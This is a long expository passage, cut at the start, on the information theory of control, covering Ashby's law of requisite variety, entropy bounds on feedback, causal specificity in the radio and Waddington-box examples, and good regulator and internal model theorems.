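H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who knows the disturbance. The whole bracket is the mutual information between disturbance and response, the number of bits that knowing one gives about the other. If a coin toss controls the heater's switch, H(R) and H(R|D) are both one bit, so the bracket is zero and the heater removes none of the variety.

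Ashby stressed that the law of requisite variety does not depend on experiment, because it concerns only how entries can be arranged in a table. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it a limited tautology and warns that people who treat it as an empirical truth may miss other ways to design a controller. The two positions are close on the logic but differ over how widely the law applies. That depends on whether a real system turns different disturbances into different outcomes, and many systems do not.

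### Controlled systems that absorb disturbances

The same 16 kinds of weather could instead surround a house whose thick walls even out small differences. With the heating off, the house settles at 20 °C in the eight milder kinds and at 12 °C in the eight colder ones. Turning the heating on raises either temperature by 8 °C. A controller that turns the heating on only in the colder weather therefore keeps the house at 20 °C in all 16 cases, although its switch has only two positions.

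Ashby extended the law to such cases. If each response turns groups of *k* disturbances into the same outcome, then

V_O ≥ V_D − log₂ k − V_R

In this house *k* is 8, so the minimum is 4 − 3 − 1 = 0 bits, which means a single temperature. The walls remove three of the four bits, and the controller removes the last. A one-bit controller can therefore counter many disturbances if the system it controls already makes most of them equivalent.

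Living things absorb disturbances to very different degrees. Ashby's extreme cases are a tortoise, whose shell reduces many kinds of blows and bites to almost nothing, and a fencer without armour, who has to see each thrust coming and parry it. The fencer needs far more information than the tortoise to avoid injury.

Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, call this absorption buffering. They point out that a popular version of the law, in which a controller must have at least as much variety as its disturbances, is false because it ignores buffering. Their example is a bacterium that copes with complicated surroundings although it can only increase or decrease its random movements. But the bacterium is a poor counterexample, because the count of two actions applies only to a single moment. If a cell can switch between running and tumbling once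 a second, it has 2⁶⁰ possible sequences in a minute.

### What the controller has to measure

In Ashby's game the regulator sees every disturbance perfectly. A more general limit covers controllers that measure badly or not at all. The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published it in 2000:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

In this formula, *X* is the system's state before the controller acts, *C* is the setting the controller chooses, and ΔH is the fall in the system's entropy when the controller acts. An open-loop controller acts without measuring the state, while a closed-loop controller measures it first. ΔH_open is the largest fall that any one action could achieve without a measurement, whatever the initial uncertainty, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between state and setting. Touchette and Lloyd state in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that each bit the controller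 gathers lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one additional bit beyond what open-loop control could achieve.

Their simplest example is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the controller can leave alone or flip. Without a measurement, neither action reduces the entropy, because an unknown bit is still unknown after a flip, so ΔH_open is zero. A controller that reads the bit and flips it only when it is 1 always leaves it at 0. The entropy falls from one bit to none, and the controller has used exactly one bit of information. If the controller had an action that reset the bit to 0 from either value, it would not need to read the bit. Like the thick walls, a reset turns different starting states into one.

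The proof relies on the fact that a reading only narrows down the possible states. Once it has the reading, the controller is in the position of an open-loop controller that starts with less uncertainty. Its action therefore can't lower the entropy by more than ΔH_open, and averaging over all readings gives

H(X′|C) ≥ H(X|C) − ΔH_open

where X′ is the state after the action. An observer who cannot see the controller's setting is at least as uncertain about the result, so H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′|C). The bound follows because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information. The argument also explains why ΔH_open has to cover every initial uncertainty. An action that does little for the original spread of states may do much more for the smaller set that remains after a reading.

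The longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, adds a faulty sensor to the one-bit example. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the bit ends at 1 instead of 0 one time in ten. The entropy falls by 0.53 bits, to 0.47, and 0.53 bits is exactly how much information the sensor provides. A sensor that is always wrong provides a full bit, so the entropy again falls to zero, but the system ends at 1 every time. The bound limits how narrowly a controller can confine the final state, but it doesn't ensure that the final state is the intended one.

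For a quantity such as temperature, the amount of information in a reading depends on the sensor's precision. If a room's temperature is equally likely to be anywhere within a 16-degree range and the sensor can identify which one-degree interval it is in, the reading provides 4 bits. A controller that uses the reading to shift the temperature can bring it within a one-degree range.

A controller can also waste information it measures. If a temperature varies randomly around its target and the sensor's error is just as variable, a reading provides half a bit. Correcting by the full reading does not reduce the typical error, because it replaces the original deviation with the sensor's error, but correcting by half the reading uses the whole half bit. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (Bania, 2019) shows that, for a system of this kind, each bit can at best reduce the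 mean squared error to a quarter of its original value, which halves the typical error.

### Why the bound weakens over many steps

The bound applies to one measurement followed by one action. Adding up the information from each step can count the same information repeatedly. Suppose a sensor reads an unchanging bit once a minute for an hour. Each reading has one bit of mutual information with the state, so the summed limit is 60 bits, which is true but useless because the state's entropy can fall by at most one bit. Bania calls the summed version "very weak" because it leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and the present control, and adds that some strategies may not satisfy it.

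Touchette and Lloyd fix this by counting only the information that each new measurement adds to the controller's history. In the example, the first reading counts as one bit and the other 59 count as nothing. But the corrected bound is less useful in another way, because it limits the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the controller's history. As they also point out, a controller has to make the system more predictable even for observers who don't know that history.

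When a system keeps producing new uncertainty, the controller has to keep measuring. Touchette and Lloyd demonstrate this with the logistic map, a formula that produces each number from the one before:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

With the parameter *r* at 3.7825, *x* jumps irregularly between 0 and 1. It would stay at about 0.7355 if it landed there exactly, but any small deviation grows by a factor of about 1.8 at each step. The controller acts only when *x* is between 0.725 and 0.745, changing *r* by seven times the deviation, which is never more than about 2 per cent of *r*. In a simulation, the controller held *x* near 0.7355 from step 50 to step 150, and the irregular jumps resumed when it stopped.

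A factor of 1.8 equals about 0.8 bits, so the controller has to gather at least roughly that much information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. Very small changes in one parameter are enough to control the system, but only if they depend on fresh measurements.

### One setting and a history of settings

A dial with 16 positions carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits if someone sets it once and leaves it. A two-position switch that a controller can set every minute has 2¹⁴⁴⁰ possible sequences of settings in a day, so it can carry up to 1,440 bits in that time, far more than the dial, even though it has fewer positions.

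A day's history of the switch carries the full 1,440 bits only if the switch is equally likely to be on or off each minute, whatever its earlier positions. If it has a 95 per cent chance of staying in the same position from one minute to the next, the history carries about 412 bits. A boiler that runs in long stretches therefore produces a history with fewer bits than one that switches erratically, even if both are on for half the day.

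In a thermostat with a fixed rule, the dial setting, the switch's starting position and the sensor's readings determine the switch's history. The dial can contribute at most 4 bits and the starting position one. If the history contains 412 bits, at least 407 of them must have come through the sensor, from the weather, open doors and the oven.

One of Ashby's exercises applies the same count to a ship. A telegraph can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room every five seconds, and the wheel can set one of 50 rudder positions each second. Together they carry about 6.3 bits per second. Since these controls are normally enough to keep a ship safe, he asks the reader to use them to estimate the usual upper limit on disturbances such as gusts, traffic and shoals. Under the extended law, this limit applies to the disturbances that remain after the hull has absorbed some of them.

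Feedback is also limited because the controller gets information about disturbances only from their effects. Ashby notes that a water bath cannot react to someone approaching with a cold flask until the water starts to cool. The better the regulation, the smaller the effects the sensor has to detect. In the room with a gain of 99, a 20-degree change in outdoor temperature moved the indoor temperature by only 0.2 degrees. Choosing among 16 heating levels over that range would require a sensor that can distinguish temperatures about an eightieth of a degree apart.

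An on-off thermostat avoids this by varying how long the boiler runs. Its sensor needs to detect only whether the room is above or below one threshold. If the boiler can switch every minute, it can run for any whole number of minutes from 0 to 60 in an hour, so a two-position switch can deliver 61 different amounts of heat. This works because the walls and air smooth out the bursts. In a room that warmed and cooled within seconds, the same bursts would make the temperature swing up and down.

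The homeostat's relay also sends one bit at a time, but most of the variety comes from the table of random numbers. Ashby compares the relay to a tap that shuts off this variety once the magnet is back within its limit. Specifying one of the switches' 390,625 arrangements takes 18.6 bits, and no relay specifies any of them. If one arrangement in eight is stable, the search narrows the possibilities by three bits.

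### Describing the regulator and its world

The bits so far have measured uncertainty about which of many possible days will occur. Description length, measured by the shortest program, applies to the record of a single day. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, uses it to study a regulator and its world as two deterministic programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. The relevant bound is

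K(x) ≤ K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R) + O(1)

The output *x* is a record from the world, such as the room temperature each minute. *W* is the program for the world, which here includes the house and the weather, and *R* is the program for the regulator. *K* is description length in bits. M(W:R), the mutual algorithmic information, is the number of bits that a joint description of *W* and *R* saves over two separate ones. O(1) is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on *W*, *R* or *x*. The number of steps is taken as given throughout.

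A joint description of *W* and *R* is enough to run them together and print *x*, so K(x) is at most K(W,R) plus a constant for the routine that runs them. By definition, M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R), and substituting this gives the bound.

Suppose the world takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and a thermostat takes 200, with 50 bits shared between them. Describing the temperature record then takes at most 1,000,150 bits, plus the constant. Without the thermostat, the limit is 1,000,000. The same calculation applies to the record of the boiler's firing, because running the two programs produces that record too. A short regulator therefore adds little to the length of the whole description, however long and varied its actions are. If the firing times take thousands of bits to describe, most of those bits cannot have come from a 200-bit thermostat.

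This is consistent with a switch that carries hundreds of bits a day, because those bits come from the world through the sensor. Given a full description of the house and the weather, specifying the firing times takes at most about 200 more bits.

A difference of a few bits in a regulator's description can still have a large effect, as when one part of the gas thermostat is reversed. The program's length does not determine how finely its settings select among outcomes, which philosophers call causal specificity. It also does not determine whether a successful regulator must contain information about its world, the subject of Ruffini's main theorem.

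### Irregular behaviour from a short rule

Behaviour that looks irregular can have a short description. One example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all change together by one rule. In the simplest kind, a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, and the rule sets a next value of 0 or 1 for each, so eight bits specify the whole rule.

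Under Rule 30, a cell whose left neighbour is 0 becomes 1 if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the left neighbour is 1, these results are reversed. When the first row is a single 1 among zeros, the centre cell takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, and continues with no obvious pattern. A program that generates its first million values needs only the rule, the starting row, the number of steps and a short routine to apply the rule.

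A record of a million coin tosses can look much like a sequence generated by a short program, but its shortest description is almost certainly about a million bits long. There are too few short programs for most sequences to have one. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the sequence. A file compressor that searches for repeated patterns might fail to shorten either record. Ruffini notes that no algorithm can calculate the shortest description length for every sequence, though some can find upper limits. An observer who finds no pattern in a record may therefore have missed a short program that could generate it.

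The description can also shrink once the surroundings are given, which separates the boiler from a bacterium that tumbles at random.

| Record | Appearance | Description on its own | Description given the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall temperature under a thermostat | steady | short | short |
| Boiler firing times | irregular | long | short |
| Centre cell of Rule 30 | irregular | short | short |
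| Tumbles of a bacterium in a uniform fluid | irregular | long | long |

Of the three irregular records, only the boiler's contains a response to disturbances. The automaton produces the same sequence on every run, and if someone changes a cell partway through, the rule has no mechanism for restoring the original pattern.

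## Dividing the credit between a switch and the system it switches

A two-position switch can carry at most one bit at a time, but that limit does not show how much of an outcome the switch determines when the outcome has other causes too. Philosophers often illustrate this problem with a radio. A listener hears the news only if the power is on and the dial is at the right station, so both controls are causes of what the listener hears. But turning the dial selects among many programmes, while the power switch only starts or stops the selected one. Woodward (2009), who introduced the example, calls a cause more specific when it has fine control over its effect, as the dial does.

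Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned the idea into a number. They define the causal specificity of a cause *C* for an effect *E* as the mutual information between the effect and the values that someone gives the cause:

I(Ĉ;E) = H(E) − H(E|Ĉ)

Here *H* is again uncertainty in bits, and the hat on *C* means that somebody sets the cause instead of observing it. A barometer's reading carries information about tomorrow's rain, but moving the needle does not change the weather, so the needle's causal specificity for rain is zero.

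Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, used the example of a radio with eight stations. If the power is always on and every dial position is equally likely, there are 3 bits of uncertainty about the programme. Knowing the dial position removes all of that uncertainty, so the dial scores 3 bits.

Suppose the power is on only half the time. The listener hears silence with probability 1/2 and each station with probability 1/16, which gives 2.5 bits of uncertainty. Someone who knows the dial position still has one bit of uncertainty, because the radio is equally likely to be on or off, so the dial scores 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 bits. Someone who knows the switch position has no uncertainty when the radio is off and 3 bits when it is on, an average of 1.5 bits, so the switch scores 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 bit.

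More generally, if the power is on for a fraction *q* of the time, the dial scores 3q bits and the switch scores −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

| Share of time the power is on | Dial | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| 90 per cent | 2.7 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Half | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 per cent | 0.3 bits | 0.47 bits |

The radio's circuits are the same in every row, but in the last row the switch is more specific than the dial. Griffiths and colleagues stress that a cause has no definite specificity until someone says how likely each of its values is.

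The scores also do not always represent shares of the credit. Many staircase lights have one switch at the top and another at the bottom, and flipping either one always changes the light. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, knowing the position of one leaves the light as likely to be on as off, so each scores zero. Together they determine the light completely, so their joint score is one bit. If either switch is held in one position, the other also scores one bit.

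### Which variations to count

The choice of variations can change which of two real causes scores higher. Cells can make 38,016 different proteins from the fruit fly's DSCAM gene by cutting and rejoining the RNA copied from it in different ways, a process called splicing. Griffiths and colleagues compared splicing with DNA in the neurons of a fly's brain. Weber reports in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* that splicing scored 15.2 bits and the DNA scored zero, because all the neurons have the same DNA.

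Weber objects that the calculation treats all the variants as equally common, which is unlikely, and that scores based on actual variation change too much from one population to another. He would count every change that has a non-negligible chance of arising naturally and that leaves the rest of the organism working normally. A mutation in a single letter of DNA qualifies, so the DNA no longer scores zero. Splicing's score hardly rises, because its enzymes cut at particular marker sequences. If the enzymes changed, the same RNA would probably have no markers for them to cut at, and splicing would stop instead of producing new proteins.

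Weber's rule makes sense for explaining why proteins can differ over evolutionary time. But the DNA that two neurons in the same brain share should score zero as an explanation of why they make different proteins.

Experiments on drive signals depend on the same choice. The three currents that researchers gave the cat on the treadmill produced three different results. If those currents were equally likely and each always had the same effect, the signal would score about 1.6 bits for the cat's movement. An experimenter who used only currents below the threshold for stepping would probably have scored the signal at zero.

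### Permissive and instructive causes

Embryologists met a similar problem in 1924, when Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold reported that a small cluster of cells transplanted into a salamander embryo made it develop a second head. Further experiments showed that the surrounding cells were already able to build a head and needed only a simple signal to do so. Biologists had at first supposed that the cluster, which they named the organizer, supplied the instructions.

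Biologists call a cause permissive if it only lets cells use an ability they already have, and instructive if it determines what the cells produce. Calcott notes that biologists disagree about whether the signals that start development are ever instructive. Scott Gilbert lists several cases, while Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart maintain that nobody has found one.

A fruit-fly gene called *eyeless*, named for mutants whose eyes are small or missing, shows how much a simple signal can start. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring activated the gene in parts of fly larvae that normally become wings, legs and antennae. The adult flies had extra eyes in those places, complete with facets and light-sensitive cells. The corresponding mouse gene also gave flies extra compound eyes like their own, although a mouse's eye has a single lens.

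Using the mouse gene instead of the fly's *eyeless* did not change the form of the eye, so that form must come mainly from the fly's other genes and cells. Later researchers also produced extra eyes with other genes, including *eyes absent* and *dachshund*, which can in turn activate *eyeless*.

How specific the signal is also depends on which outcome we consider. Suppose an experimenter could switch *eyeless* on or off separately in ten patches of tissue, and each patch where it was on grew an eye. If every combination of settings were equally likely, the settings would have ten bits of specificity for where the eyes appeared, but none for how the facets were arranged within an eye.

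### A switch that other causes can rewire

Woodward suggested that permissive causes might simply be less specific than instructive ones. Calcott thinks this misses the embryologists' puzzle about how such a simple signal could switch so reliably between such complicated results. A radio does not help explain this, because its power switch works as a switch wherever the dial is. Calcott therefore invented a device in which one cause determines whether another works as a switch.

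He called it the Waddington box, after the biologist Conrad Waddington, who pictured a developing cell as a marble rolling through a landscape of valleys. The box is an upright board with two slots at the top, pins in the middle and four buckets at the bottom. A ball dropped into a slot bounces off the pins and lands in a bucket. The slots represent the presence or absence of a developmental signal, the pins represent the genes, and the buckets represent types of cell.

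Four of the possible layouts show what the pins can do. The table assumes that both slots are equally likely.

| Layout of the pins | Ball from the left slot | Ball from the right slot | Specificity of the slots | Uncertainty left once the slot is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | any bucket, more often on the left | any bucket, more often on the right | 0.18 bits | 1.8 bits |
| One funnel | bucket 3 | bucket 3 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
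| Divided | bucket 1 or 2, equally often | bucket 3 or 4, equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two funnels | bucket 2 | bucket 3 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Only the layout with two funnels makes the slots a reliable switch. The divided layout gives the slots the same specificity but leaves it to chance which of two buckets the ball reaches. Calcott calls a cause "precise" when knowing its value leaves no uncertainty about the effect. In his view, the slots are a permissive cause when they can switch the outcome precisely but could not do so under a different layout.

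The pins are the instructive cause because they control the relation between slot and bucket. Calcott simulated all 3,306,664 layouts that fitted his rules for placing the pins, and they produced 5,683 different relations. If all layouts are equally likely, the pins have about 8.2 bits of specificity for the relation. About one layout in 170 (19,426 in total) gives the same result as the two funnels, so a random layout would rarely produce this switch.

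Comparing the two causes directly, with both varying, gives a very different result. The slots have about 0.67 bits of specificity for the bucket, and the pins have only 0.26. Averaging over the slots hides most of the pins' effect, because many pin layouts send the two balls to different places without making any one bucket much more likely overall.

Calcott calls the direct comparison "competitive" and his own analysis "hierarchical". Someone could also reverse the hierarchy by fixing the slot and varying the pins, but Calcott chose his order because a signal may be present in one cell and absent in another during a single animal's development, while genetic changes accumulate over generations. The same reasoning applies to the salamander robot, whose drive changes from moment to moment while its connections stay fixed.

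The hierarchical analysis captures something that the competitive one leaves out, but its numbers apply only to the toy model. Calcott limited the layouts partly to make the calculation manageable. Other rules could give a figure other than 8.2 bits, so that figure is not an estimate of how much the genes of a real embryo contribute.

### Bourrat's objection

Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, objects that Calcott overlooked half of Woodward's account. Besides fine control, Woodward discussed whether a relation is one-to-one, with each state of the cause producing its own effect and each effect coming from only one state of the cause. Calcott's precision requires only that each state of the cause has one effect. Bourrat measures departures from a one-to-one relation in both directions:

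VI = H(E|Ĉ) + H(Ĉ|E)

He then divides VI, the variation of information, by the joint uncertainty about cause and effect, H(Ĉ,E). The result ranges from 0, for a perfect one-to-one relation, to 1. In the Waddington box it is 0 for two funnels, 0.5 for the divided layout, about 0.93 for evenly spaced pins and 1 for a single funnel. The measure separates the reliable switch from the other three layouts without a new concept of precision.

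Bourrat then uses both of Woodward's ideas to compare causes. He counts one cause as permissive relative to another if it has lower specificity and is further from one-to-one. The next table applies this to the radio with the power on half the time.

| Radio | Specificity of dial | Specificity of switch | Dial's departure from one-to-one | Switch's departure from one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
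| 8 stations | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| 16 stations | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0.60 | 0.67 |

With 16 stations the switch meets both conditions, but with eight it is slightly closer to one-to-one than the dial. Bourrat calculates that the dial needs about ten positions before the two conditions agree, and accepts that the distinction loses its appeal below that number. The result is awkward because the power switch does the same job in both radios.

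Calcott, in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, replied that one minus Bourrat's normalised measure simplifies to I(Ĉ;E)/H(Ĉ,E), which is the original specificity as a fraction of the joint uncertainty. He also saw no reason to merge the two ideas, since a cause can score high on one and low on the other. DNA, for example, has enormous numbers of sequences that lead to many different products, but the relation is far from one-to-one because different sequences can produce the same protein.

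Bourrat and Calcott disagree mainly about what biologists mean by "permissive". Bourrat compares a permissive cause to the oxygen around a match, a background condition for the fire, and an instructive cause to the strike that lights it. Calcott answers that a signal like the organizer's is always a trigger, like the strike. Biologists asked whether that trigger was permissive or instructive and found that it was permissive. On Bourrat's comparison, this finding would make the signal a background condition, although its role in the experiment stayed the same.

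Calcott also described what a radio would have to do to match the box. It might play classical music with the switch on and jazz with the switch off. Turning the dial would then make it play a random mixture of classical and jazz with the switch on and the news with the switch off. No ordinary radio does this, but in *Being Precise about Precision and One-to-One Specificity* Bourrat responded that a radio with a second dial could, and that such a radio is no further from real biology than a board with pins. He added that the biologists he quotes mostly use "permissive" for background conditions, and that Calcott's precision is one of the two terms in Bourrat's own measure.

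Bourrat is right about the mathematics, since H(E|Ĉ) appears in his formula and is the only term that differs between the divided layout and the two funnels. But his second dial would do the same job as Calcott's pins by changing what the other controls do. Calcott's analysis is therefore more useful for simple control signals, whatever biologists decide to call permissive. For example, atropine changed the relation between current and behaviour in the cat, just as moving the pins changes the relation between slot and bucket.

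### Triggering and structuring causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a related conceptual distinction in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A triggering cause explains why a behaviour happens now, while a structuring cause explains why that trigger produces this behaviour and not another. In an example from a later paper, a terrorist wires a bomb to the ignition of a general's car, and the bomb explodes when the general turns the key. Turning the key triggers the explosion, but the terrorist's wiring explains why it causes an explosion instead of starting the engine.

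Dretske's structuring cause comes before Calcott's instructive cause. The wiring in the car corresponds to the layout of the pins, and the terrorist who wired it corresponds to whoever placed them. A designer connects a thermostat to a boiler, and learning connects a bell to a dog's salivation. In the cat, evolution and development produced the spinal networks that turn a steady current into steps.

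The distinction helps assess the common complaint that a switch does not "really" explain the behaviour it starts. The switch does not explain the form of the behaviour, which differed between the two strains of female mice under the same stimulation, but it does explain the timing. A male mouse that attacks when the light comes on would probably not have attacked at that moment without it, and a complete history of his brain until then would not predict when the experimenter would press the button.

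Dretske's pair of causes also does not explain well why one behaviour occurs rather than another. In the male mice that mounted or attacked depending on the brightness of the light, the light explains both which behaviour occurred and when. Evolution and development explain why these mice respond to the two strengths in this way, but not why a particular trial ended in an attack. The brightness of the light helps explain that outcome, and causal specificity measures how finely the brightness selects among the possible outcomes.

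A simple control can also be a structuring cause, so a control parameter's simplicity does not determine which kind of cause it is. When the temperature in a hall falls to 19 degrees, the fall triggers the boiler. The boiler starts at 19 rather than 17 because someone turned the dial that morning, which changed the relation between temperature and heating. Turning the dial is a minor change compared with the installer's wiring, since it only moves a threshold in a mechanism that somebody else built.

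Ashby's homeostat combines both roles in one event. When the relay triggers a step of the switch, the step restructures the machine, so the same push on a magnet may then have a different result.

Evolution is the most disputed of the structuring causes. Dretske, following the philosopher Elliott Sober, doubted that natural selection explains why a particular animal is built as it is. If a school admits only children who can read, the rule explains why everyone in the class can read, but not why any one child can. Similarly, selection might explain why cats with a working spinal network are common, but a particular cat has one because of its genes and development. Dretske thought learning was different, because it changes connections within an individual that later produce that same individual's behaviour.

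Karen Neander replied that this comparison leaves out what selection does over many generations. When selection makes one useful change common, a second change is more likely to arise in an animal that already has the first. Admitting readers to the school, by contrast, does not make new readers more likely to appear. Neander's point is persuasive for a network that needs many parts to work together, because such a network would hardly ever arise in a single step. It gives selection a role in explaining how such networks came to exist, but explaining why one cat can gallop still requires the details of its own inheritance and growth.

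## Whether a successful regulator must contain a model

A household thermostat keeps the hall close to 20 °C without a plan of the house or a weather forecast. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed to prove that regulation always requires a model of the regulated system. If this were true in a strong sense, every successful controller would need to contain a detailed copy of the system it controls, and a simple control parameter could never be enough. Later researchers have proved several related theorems, which differ in their requirements for a regulator and their definitions of a model.

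### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's set-up resembles the game behind the law of requisite variety. At an airport, for example, snow and mechanical failures disturb a system whose state *S* includes the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks. The control tower makes a response *R*, and *S* and *R* together determine the outcome *Z*. The best regulators minimise the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z). Conant and Ashby assume that each state occurs with a fixed probability, and they describe a regulator by the probability of each response in each state.

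According to the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators makes exactly one response to each state, so its response is a function *h* of the state. The proof first shows that all the responses a best regulator uses in a given state lead to the same outcome. Suppose that in some state of the weather a heater's controller sometimes makes a response that leads to 20 degrees and sometimes one that leads to 21. If 20 is the more common outcome overall, replacing the second response with the first slightly more often makes the outcomes more uneven, which lowers their entropy, so the controller was not one of the best. Second, the regulator can therefore keep one response for each state and drop the rest without changing the outcomes, which makes its response a function of the state.

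Only the second step needs the word "simplest". Suppose a house has two identical heaters, and in cold weather its controller tosses a coin to decide which to light. The temperature stays as steady as if the controller always lit the left one, but the response is not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that such regulators are equally good without being models, and called them unnecessarily complex.

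The function *h* also contains very little detail as a model. In the thick-walled house described earlier, the best controller turns the heating on in eight kinds of weather and off in the other eight, so *h* reduces 16 kinds of weather to two responses. If the walls could hold 20 degrees in all 16, a switch jammed at "off" would also be a best regulator, and *h* would give the same response to everything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models* and do not accept a fixed response to each state as meaningful evidence of a model. Like Touchette and Lloyd's bound, the entropy criterion also does not distinguish an intended steady outcome from an unintended one.

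Conant and Ashby knew that the word "model" could be used very broadly. Their examples ranged from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a map of an underground railway, and they found no natural boundary. They conceded that almost any claim like theirs could be made true by adjusting the definitions, but still concluded that designers have to build models and that a brain has to learn by forming them. The proof does not support these conclusions, because a list of responses need not predict anything. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

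### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more exact result for a narrower task. Suppose a heater has to bring the error to exactly zero, whatever steady temperature the room would have without it. In the room described earlier, it has to add 10 degrees on the mild day and 30 on the cold one. Once the error is zero, a controller that senses only the error receives the same input on both days. The difference between 10 and 30 must then come from something inside the controller that keeps its value while the error is zero.

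An integrator, which accumulates past error, is an internal model of a constant disturbance in the sense that both obey the same equation. When the error is zero, the integrator's output *u* obeys du/dt = 0, as a constant disturbance does. If the outdoor temperature followed a daily sine wave, the controller would need an oscillator with a period of 24 hours to keep the error at zero.

In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, Sontag calls the internal model principle a "mold" for many possible theorems. Francis and Wonham proved the best-known one in the 1970s for linear systems. They required the controller to succeed even when the properties of the equipment it controls change. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because a system whose error is zero whatever happens regulates perfectly without containing a model.

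Sontag instead required the output to react to sudden changes in the input, as when a bacterium responds to fresh attractant and then adapts. In a mathematical model of *E. coli*, he found that the total concentration of two forms of the receptor acts as an integrator, because it changes at a rate equal to the error in receptor activity. This integrator is an internal model only of a constant attractant concentration, and contains nothing about where food is or how a cell swims.

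*Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) gives a version for controllers with several inputs and outputs. A controller that already stabilises the system can follow the target signals despite changes in the equipment if and only if it contains the dynamics that generate the persistent parts of those signals. This condition may be too strong for a controller that only has to cancel disturbances, with no changing target to follow.

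Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind a more abstract version:

- The environment runs by itself, and the controller observes the full state of the equipment it controls.
- From every starting state, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
- Once there, the controller runs without using its input.
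- Each state of the environment then occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

In their definition, a model is a simpler system that keeps in step with the original. For example, a 12-hour clock is a model of a 24-hour clock. It doesn't distinguish morning from afternoon, but the two clocks still agree after both advance by an hour.

Baltieri and colleagues consider the third assumption strong and the fourth hard to justify. The third fails for any controller that must keep correcting random disturbances to stay within a margin, and for an ordinary thermostat, which measures the temperature continuously. Ruffini notes that an on-off thermostat also cycles around its setting and has no integrator. The proportional heater has none either, and it always falls slightly short of its target. A household can tolerate that error, so its heating controller can do without an internal model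 of this kind.

### Beliefs that an observer assigns

The theorem in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), by Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, covers every regulator in a simple deterministic setting because the model it refers to is part of an observer's interpretation of the device.

The agent and its environment are two coupled machines that move in steps. The agent's internal state *x* determines its action. The environment, in state *y*, reacts by moving to a new state *y′* and giving the agent a sensor reading. The reading and *x* determine the agent's new state *x′*. An observer chooses a good set, the set of pairs (*x*, *y*) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a regulating set, a non-empty set of pairs that the coupled machines never leave once in it.

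For example, suppose a thermostat controls a room that gains a degree at each step with the heating on and loses one with it off. The sensor reports whether the new temperature is below 20, and the thermostat goes to "on" if it is and "off" otherwise. The good set is every pair with a temperature from 18 to 21.

| Thermostat now | Room now | Room next | Sensor reading | Thermostat next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
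| on | 18 | 19 | below 20 | on |
| on | 19 | 20 | not below 20 | off |
| off | 20 | 19 | below 20 | on |
| off | 21 | 20 | not below 20 | off |

Each row leads to a pair that begins another row, so the four starting pairs form a regulating set.

The observer now assigns to each internal state *x* a belief B(x), the set of all environment states that appear with *x* in the regulating set. For "on" the belief is that the room is at 18 or 19, and for "off" that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs have to be consistent, which for Virgo and colleagues means that after each reading they still include every state that a careful person would think possible. Someone who knows that the room is at 18 or 19 with the heating on can predict 19 or 20 next, and a reading of "below 20" leaves only 19. The thermostat stays on, so the belief assigned to it is still 18 or 19, and the definition allows this forgetting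 because 19 is included.

The central result is that the machines never leave a set of pairs if, and only if, the beliefs defined from that set are consistent. The proof goes in both directions:

1. Suppose the machines never leave the set. Take an internal state *x* and any *y* in B(x), so that (x, y) is in the set. One step later the machines are at (x′, y′), which is also in the set, so *y′* is in B(x′). This holds for every *y* that the careful person thought possible at the start. B(x′) therefore includes everything they could still think possible after the reading.
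2. Suppose the beliefs are consistent. Take any pair (x, y) in the set, so that *y* is in B(x). The careful person thinks *y* possible, so after the reading they must think *y′* possible. Consistency then places *y′* in B(x′), which means that (x′, y′) is in the set. The machines therefore never leave it.

The rest of the theorem follows from the definitions. The set is non-empty exactly when at least one internal state has a non-empty belief. It lies inside the good set exactly when every environment state in each belief is acceptable. An agent is therefore a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as consistently believing that its goal is met.

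The beliefs are the regulating set in another notation, so the proof is short and the theorem is general, but it reveals little about the device. An observer could have chosen a smaller regulating set with only the two middle rows of the table, and the same thermostat would then count as certain of the exact temperature. Its supposed knowledge that heating adds a degree comes from the observer's description of the room, and no part of the thermostat stores it.

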